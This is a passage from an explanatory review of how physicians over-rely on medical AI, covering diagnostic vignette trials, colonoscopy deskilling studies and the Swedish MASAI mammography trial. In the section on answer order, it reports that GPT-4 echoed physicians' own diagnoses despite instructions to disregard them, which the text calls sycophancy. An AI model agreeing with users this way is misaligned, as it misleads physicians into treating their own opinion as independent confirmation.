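Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

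weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives the AI's advice is 0 if the expert ignores it and 1 if the expert adopts it completely. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a version of this measure limited to that range, the researchers found an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more, so a hospital should not treat a physician's confidence as evidence of independent checking.

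In other research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and advice from an algorithm about 0.45. The gap suggests that the source of advice matters, contrary to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. But the figures come from different tasks and people, and it is sensible to give more weight to a more accurate adviser.

The 7% is the share of all 560 assessments in which an expert switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. It is not the share of wrong AI answers that experts followed, because in many of the 560 the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so no harmful reversal was possible. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 assessments and the experts had begun on the correct side in 100 of those, the 38 reversals would be 38% of the cases in which the AI could mislead someone.

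The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer corrects, is a more useful figure for oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to measuring it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even very experienced ones only 46%.

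### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In practice, a physician who follows wrong AI advice might later notice that patients are not responding as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They recruited 105 physicians for one experiment and 118 for a second through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

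The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it had no effect in either. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
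| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions produced evidence that seemed to confirm the AI's classification. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the others. A physician who only noticed which group did better would conclude that the classification was correct. To find the mistake, she would have had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients across the two groups.

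That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, because about 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not the physician gave them the drug. The physicians still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and as more effective for the patients whom the AI had called sensitive. They had treated most of those patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only six or seven out of 30.

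Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this system was reliable, to follow it more closely. These physicians did not follow it more closely in the first experiment, the only one that measured attitudes. A hospital that asks staff what they think of AI may therefore misjudge who is most likely to follow wrong AI answers.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that the behaviour may therefore have been partly reasonable, but argue that the ratings of effectiveness should still have reflected the recoveries. In their earlier study, members of the public showed the same pattern when the classification was not presented as the work of an AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman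 and Shimizu's view that people trust a plausible label whatever its source.

Having a medical degree and an average of more than ten years in practice did not protect these physicians from following wrong AI answers. In a real clinic, the evidence would be harder to interpret because outcomes arrive weeks later and patients differ in many ways. Someone with access to the records of many patients, including some whom physicians treated against the AI's advice, is much more likely to find a wrong classification than any one physician.

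### Explanations and traffic lights

Developers often propose that the AI explain its answers so that physicians can reject those with bad reasons. In an early study of hospital clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a deliberately biased model.

In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations of the algorithm's answers improved decisions when the algorithm was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. This makes sense if students treated an explanation as a reason to believe the answer rather than as something to check. Students may be easier to persuade than experienced physicians, though.

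A test of average accuracy can hide this harm. Suppose explanations raise physicians' accuracy by 6 points when the AI is right and lower it by 6 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises by 4.8 points and the explanations seem to work. But physicians have become worse at catching the AI's errors, which the explanations were meant to help them catch.

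In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead tried to direct physicians' attention with behavioural nudges, which change how people see a choice without removing any options. The trial enrolled 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues.

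The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

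The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or substantial. Because both groups had AI training, this benefit was in addition to any from the training.

The traffic light also gave physicians a useful second opinion from three models, so the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than from more careful thinking. The test conditions were also favourable because researchers had inserted the errors, and a model may detect someone else's planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If all three models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and the physician would have less reason to check it than without the traffic light.

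The 7.6 points also cover all six vignettes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice. A complete evaluation would count correct recommendations that physicians rejected because of a red or orange light. It would also last for months, to check whether physicians start to ignore the lights as they ignore repeated alerts. That could happen because green requires complete confidence from three models, so most lights in daily use might be orange.

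### Who answers first

Another possible safeguard is to make the physician commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes Columbia University research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

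*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and physician-first use of GPT-4. One co-author, Eric Horvitz, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The researchers wrote a detailed prompt that had GPT-4 produce its own diagnoses, compare them with the physician's and criticise each one. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's answer before writing their own. The 43 in the physician-first group answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system with the case, read its response and then kept or revised their answers.

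Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two groups that used AI could easily be chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 9 points higher.

This is compatible with the Columbia research. If an AI scores higher than physicians, those who defer to it will usually improve. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows the benefits of deference much more clearly than its harms. The better order therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong at the task and whether the physician would have avoided its errors without it.

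Asking the physician first also leaves a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her. In the physician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. A hospital that saved both answers could monitor these changes in ordinary work. Physicians would also keep practising diagnosis without help. Among participants who followed the instructions, the physician-first order took about a minute and a half longer per case, which may be too long in a crowded clinic.

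The physician's answer can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer. The model was sometimes influenced even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. A physician may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects her own opinion. Developers could probably avoid this by having the model analyse the case in a separate session, before it receives the physician's answer.

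AI can also critique a plan that the physician has already made. If the physician rejects a wrong critique, the patient still gets the care the physician had planned. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement separately, because both groups had access to the critique, and in 10% of physician-first cases the system failed to display the joint analysis. One physician had to correct the AI when it claimed that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, an error that was easy to see because the vignette included the temperature.

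### What training might add

None of these trials randomly assigned some physicians to AI training and others to none. An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 participants, because it was testing access to ChatGPT-4o. Comparisons between trials give only hints. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians who used ordinary GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and found a clear improvement, which they attribute to their collaborative design. But 32% of the physicians in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

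*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also suggests that physicians may benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. However, getting more out of correct advice and catching wrong advice are different skills. A course on writing better prompts could improve the first but weaken the second by making the tool seem more dependable.

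*Do as AI say* proposes training physicians on a specific tool before they use it, with a library of cases selected to show where the tool does well and where it fails. A radiologist could learn, for example, that a program misses small fractures near the edge of an image, which is more useful than knowing only that AI can be wrong. The proposal is untested, and the developer would have to update the library whenever the program changed.

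A proper test of training would randomly assign physicians to no training, a general course, or practice on the tool's own errors with feedback. It would count how often they followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice, then repeat the count several months later. Training may not help, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in laboratory research on automation.

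### From vignettes to patients

Vignette studies could understate or overstate over-reliance in medical practice. In Pakistan, half of the advice given to physicians in the affected groups was wrong. An AI in routine use should be wrong far less often, so physicians might become complacent and catch a smaller share of its errors. On the other hand, a physician with a real patient can ask another question, repeat the examination or wait for a test result. The vignettes supplied all the findings in advance, so the physicians could not discover new evidence that contradicted the AI.

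Studies of real care have mostly tested whether AI helps overall. In an early one at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, an AI reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and flagged possible problems. Clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The AI acted as a critic, starting from the clinician's own plan.

A Kenyan trial reported in 2026 found that AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a physician in India published in the Hindustan Times. Possible reasons are that many infections clear up whatever the diagnosis, two diagnoses may call for the same drug, and some patients cannot afford the treatment the better diagnosis calls for. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A gain of several points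 on a vignette score does not mean that patients recover more often.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for over-reliance among physicians treating real patients. In this randomised trial, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and prepared an assessment. A classification program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had received this help from those of physicians who had not. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

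That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot's assessment usually matched what the physician would have written, copied notes and independent notes would look much the same. A physician who copied one serious mistake in every hundred visits would barely affect the comparison. To measure over-reliance in practice, researchers would have to search the records for cases in which the AI was wrong and count how many of those mistakes the physician let through.

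## Colonoscopy: how doctors perform after months with AI

Vignette studies last an hour or two, too short for anyone to lose a skill. In colonoscopy, researchers have tested how well doctors perform without AI after months or years of working with it. The evidence of deskilling that Ong and colleagues cited came from endoscopists at four Polish centres, and later studies have not clearly confirmed or refuted it.

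### Polyp detection and how doctors measure it

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, which are growths that can develop into cancer, and removing them prevents some cancers.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Its autonomy level is low, because the endoscopist steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a real polyp and removes any polyp found. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a polyp hidden behind a fold gets no box. Over-reliance would therefore mostly lead to missed polyps.

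The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. ADR predicts patients' later risk of cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes an analysis of more than 420,000 colonoscopies in the Dutch screening programme. Patients whose endoscopist was outside the top fifth for ADR had roughly two to three times the risk of a cancer appearing more than four years later, compared with patients whose endoscopist was in the top fifth.

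The ADR is also a crude measure, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. Software can raise it by finding small growths that might never have become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a meta-analysis in which CADe raised the ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%, but detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. Current clinical guidance makes no firm recommendation for or against routine use of CADe.

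### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in a randomised trial of CADe. The centres introduced the software in November and December 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

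The researchers compared unaided diagnostic examinations in the three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
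|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations with an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study, and described it as an early signal.

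The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations in both periods. If they were missing more adenomas overall, most of those were probably small. There were too few advanced adenomas to be sure, since the confidence interval includes a drop of almost half in their detection rate.

### What else could have lowered the rate

The patients differed somewhat between the two periods the study compared. Those examined after the AI arrived were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and older patients have more adenomas. But age can explain only a little of the fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age alone to lower the ADR by 6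 points, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift. The later period also included more men, which should have raised the rate. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimated effect hardly changed.

Unrecorded differences between patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was "other" or unknown for about 70% of patients in both periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Patients who had waited months may have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not reflect.

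The suspension also affected workload, as diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, because they had stopped doing screening examinations, but they may have worked through the waiting list faster. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether anyone hurried.

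The detection rate with AI is a further reason for caution. An earlier randomised trial of the same device found a relative increase in ADR of about 20%. That increase would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the Polish doctors reached only 25.3% with AI. Something seems to have lowered detection even when AI was on. The doctors may have searched less carefully, but fewer adenomas among the patients or more hurried examinations would produce the same pattern.

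Chance may explain why detection rates fell more at some centres than at others. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to be lower in the next three, an effect called regression to the mean.

Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing boxes around polyps may search less carefully and keep doing so when the system is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used CADe, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

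The speed of the fall also suggests a lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill. On average, each doctor did only about 39 of the counted examinations with AI. A doctor with 27 years of experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like that quickly, but how she searches could change within weeks. The remedy depends on the cause, because an inattentive doctor might recover as soon as she knows that no software is helping, while one who has lost the ability would need to practise.

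The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparison group. If detection rates had stayed steady at similar centres without AI over the same months, seasonal changes and the suspension of screening would be much less plausible causes.

### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

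The researchers used the doctors' ADRs from before the software arrived to divide them into high detectors (25% or above) and low detectors. They tracked each group with a cumulative-sum chart, a running total that shows whether results are drifting from an expected level. Both groups improved when using CADe. Without it, high detectors continued to improve and low detectors showed no significant change. Neither group got worse, unlike the doctors in the Polish study.

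The centre had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used CADe, so its results can't show whether reliance on the software reduced doctors' skill. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, overstates the results by calling them the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. Doctors often improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. If experience would have raised the low detectors' rate by four points and reliance on the software lowered it by four, their measured rate would stay the same.

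The editorial notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its research team. It also describes the fall in detection in the Polish study as worst among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were highly experienced. Still, the Japanese doctors alternated between AI and unaided work for three years, compared with a few months for the Polish doctors. If a few months of this reliably reduced unaided detection by a fifth, three years should probably have caused at least some decline.

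### Switching the software off in Norway

The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without CADe, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

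The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after CADe was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp after CADe was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting effect of that size looks unlikely. But the interval is still consistent with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%.

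Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors worked unaided after the software was gone, while the Polish doctors worked unaided on some days and still used it on others. The Polish effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit the idea that they paid less attention but kept their skill.

Two features of the Norwegian trial make it less reassuring. First, the experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with CADe than without it, and some participants found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignored the software would have had little opportunity to become dependent on it. Second, the trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish data suggest that any decline was in detecting small adenomas. Doctors could have missed more of these tiny polyps after using CADe without affecting the trial's result.

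All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced group reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven doctors in that group did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Whether AI distracts doctors from serious lesions

The Japanese data led to a separate dispute about how doctors perform while using AI. In their February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East noted that doctors at the Japanese centre found larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software. They suggested that CADe distracts endoscopists from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. If so, a doctor's ADR could rise while her patients became less safe.

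Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas with CADe and 79 without it, and 16 invasive cancers with it and 31 without it. It gives the high-grade adenomas as 3.0% and 4.6%, a significant difference. But the high-grade adenoma counts are nearly equal and each group had 2,356 patients, so the percentages make sense only as shares of all the lesions found. CADe adds many small adenomas to that total, so the share of high-grade ones falls even if doctors find just as many.

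A 31 to 16 split in cancers between equal groups would occur by chance about one time in 30. That deserves attention, but it is much weaker evidence than the letter's P value of 0.001 suggests. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and Okumura argues that CADe is unlikely to help detect lesions this large. On this view, more patients with cancer happened to be in the rooms without the software. It is also hard to believe that a box around a tiny polyp would make an endoscopist overlook a 2 cm tumour.

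Randomised evidence does not support the letter's claim either. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the additional adenomas found with AI were mostly tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas was similar in the two groups. Henry and East are more justified in saying that nobody has shown that a higher ADR achieved with AI prevents more cancers, and Okumura agrees with them on this point.

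### The Veterans study and what it leaves open

The largest study tested CADe across the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US health system for military veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The VA supplied the devices to 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, and 97 others served as controls.

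The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities, so the gain relative to the controls was about 4.9 percentage points. Detection of other lesions did not change significantly.

This design avoids a problem that Budzyń and colleagues identified in earlier trials, many of which had the same doctors work with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI made those doctors worse at unaided examinations, the control results would be lower than in normal practice, and the comparison would exaggerate AI's benefit. In the VA study, the control results came from facilities that had not received the devices. Detection still improved with CADe, so a decline in doctors' unaided performance after using AI cannot explain the whole benefit.

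But the study answers whether detection improves when CADe is available. It does not answer how well the doctors would do without it. The 54.9% combines what a doctor finds unaided with what the software adds:

detection with AI = unaided detection + additional detection from AI

An ADR of 54.9% with the software could mean that unaided detection stayed at 50.7% and the software added 4.2 points, or that unaided detection had fallen to 47.7% and the software added 7.2. A hospital that monitors only its overall ADR would see the same improvement in both cases, and would discover a drop in unaided detection only when the software failed or a doctor moved to a clinic without it.

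The data also do not show which examinations used CADe. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of 124 surveyed endoscopists reported using it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about over-reliance. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on skill is undetermined.

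The VA could have tested this by switching the devices off at some of the 42 facilities for a few months. Instead, it has decided to buy them for all of its about 155 endoscopy units, which perform around 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The decision is reasonable given the gain in detection, but the VA will soon have no group of endoscopists who have not used CADe.

### A trial that could settle it

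Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant experiences both conditions in random order. An ordinary crossover trial assumes that the effect of one condition has worn off before the next begins. Here, whether the effect wears off is part of the question, so the trial would need a period without AI after the first group had used it. It could randomly assign endoscopists who had never used CADe to one of two schedules:

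| Months | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No AI | No AI |
| 4–9 | AI, except on randomly chosen days | No AI |
| 10–12 | No AI | No AI |
| 13–18 | No AI | AI, except on randomly chosen days |

In months 4 to 9, researchers would compare group A's unaided days with group B's examinations. A lower detection rate in group A would show that using AI harms doctors' unaided work during the months they are using it, as the Polish study suggests. A change in national screening policy would affect both groups, so it could not explain the difference.

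Months 10 to 12 would distinguish poor attention from lost skill. If group A recovered within a few weeks of losing the software, poor attention would be the more likely cause. If group A stayed behind group B for the full three months, its doctors would probably have lost some skill. The last period would repeat the test with the groups reversed and show whether group A eventually caught up.

Researchers would need to randomly assign patients to doctors or dates, so that neither group had more patients with adenomas. They would also record withdrawal time and the size of each polyp. On unaided days, the software could run silently with its boxes hidden from the doctor. Experts could then review the video for polyps that appeared on the screen but that the doctor did not notice, which would distinguish poor recognition from poor handling of the camera.

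Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, the approximate number of unaided examinations in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the Polish fall, from 28.4% to 22.4%, would take about 820 examinations per group. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400. If each doctor did 50 unaided examinations in months 4 to 9, reaching 3,400 would take nearly 70 doctors per group. The number needed would be higher still because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other. The Polish study had 19 doctors and the Norwegian study had 13.

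### The case for regular unaided sessions

Hospitals could also schedule regular sessions in which endoscopists work without CADe, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand. The doctors would keep practising the search for polyps, and the hospital could monitor how well they find them unaided. Unaided skill remains useful even where the software is always available, because the doctor still has to expose the whole lining to the camera and notice polyps the software misses.

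The harm from doing some examinations without AI appears modest. Suppose a hospital did one examination in ten without AI, and the adenoma detection rate in those examinations fell by the 4.9 percentage points that the VA gained. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would be examined without AI, and doctors would find no adenoma in about five patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Most of the missed growths would probably be small. A hospital could reduce the harm further by keeping the software on for high-risk patients.

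It is much less certain that the sessions would work, because the doctors in the Polish study already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after the software arrived. If AI caused the fall in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not fall. Practice alone may not be enough if the doctor never learns what she missed. Sessions with feedback, such as a review of the polyps that the silent software detected, seem more promising, but they need a trial too. Budzyń and colleagues propose other remedies, including explainable AI and cognitive forcing, which means making the doctor think through a decision before accepting the AI's advice.

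The argument for unaided work is strongest for trainees, who have not yet learned the skill. In Norway, the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with CADe, but after its removal their odds of finding one were almost the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. They had learned little from using the software. Pedersen and colleagues still recommend prioritising trainees and early-career endoscopists for CADe, because these doctors benefit most while using it.

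An editorial on the VA study, described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), warns that the software could act as a crutch that hides a trainee's poor skills until someone takes it away. Training programmes could require trainees to reach a set detection rate unaided before they use CADe routinely. Until then, their patients would miss some of the software's benefit, unless a supervisor watched the same video and pointed out what the trainee missed.

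## Breast screening: letting AI decide how many radiologists read

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects every patient's bowel whatever the software marks, but in breast screening AI can also determine how many doctors look at a woman's images.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). They either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Swedish screening finds about five per 1,000, so the second reader adds roughly a tenth. Many countries do not have enough radiologists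 to keep reading every mammogram twice.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them on the previous mammogram. But in retrospective reviews, 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on that mammogram. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and counting them is an important way to check what readers miss.

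### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

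In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read the examination.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, plus a flag in the worklist |

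Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images without them. They were also told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The software failed to produce a score in 0.7% of examinations, and these got the standard reading.

The trial limited the marks to higher scores because too many could distract readers or cause false positives. An older generation of computer-aided detection (CAD), which US clinics widely adopted in the 2000s, had this problem. Lång and colleagues cite research by Fenton and colleagues, who found that after clinics introduced CAD, detection of in situ cancers (those that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. That increase could be due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. CAD also increased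 false positives and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

### More cancers from fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection and workload for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the results that required two years of follow-up.

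| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

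The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. The upper confidence limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The result is good evidence that removing nearly half the readings did not cause many more interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents them.

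The gain in sensitivity needs similar care, because of how the researchers calculated it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Most of the improvement came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so apart from chance, the extra diagnoses must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light at a later screening or not at all. Later screening rounds should show how many there were of each.

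### One reader or two as an autonomy choice

The AI in MASAI has a low level of autonomy over diagnosis, because a radiologist reads every mammogram and makes the final decision to recall. But the AI also decides whether a second radiologist will read the mammogram, and nobody approves that decision. A hospital that described the system only as decision support would overlook this.

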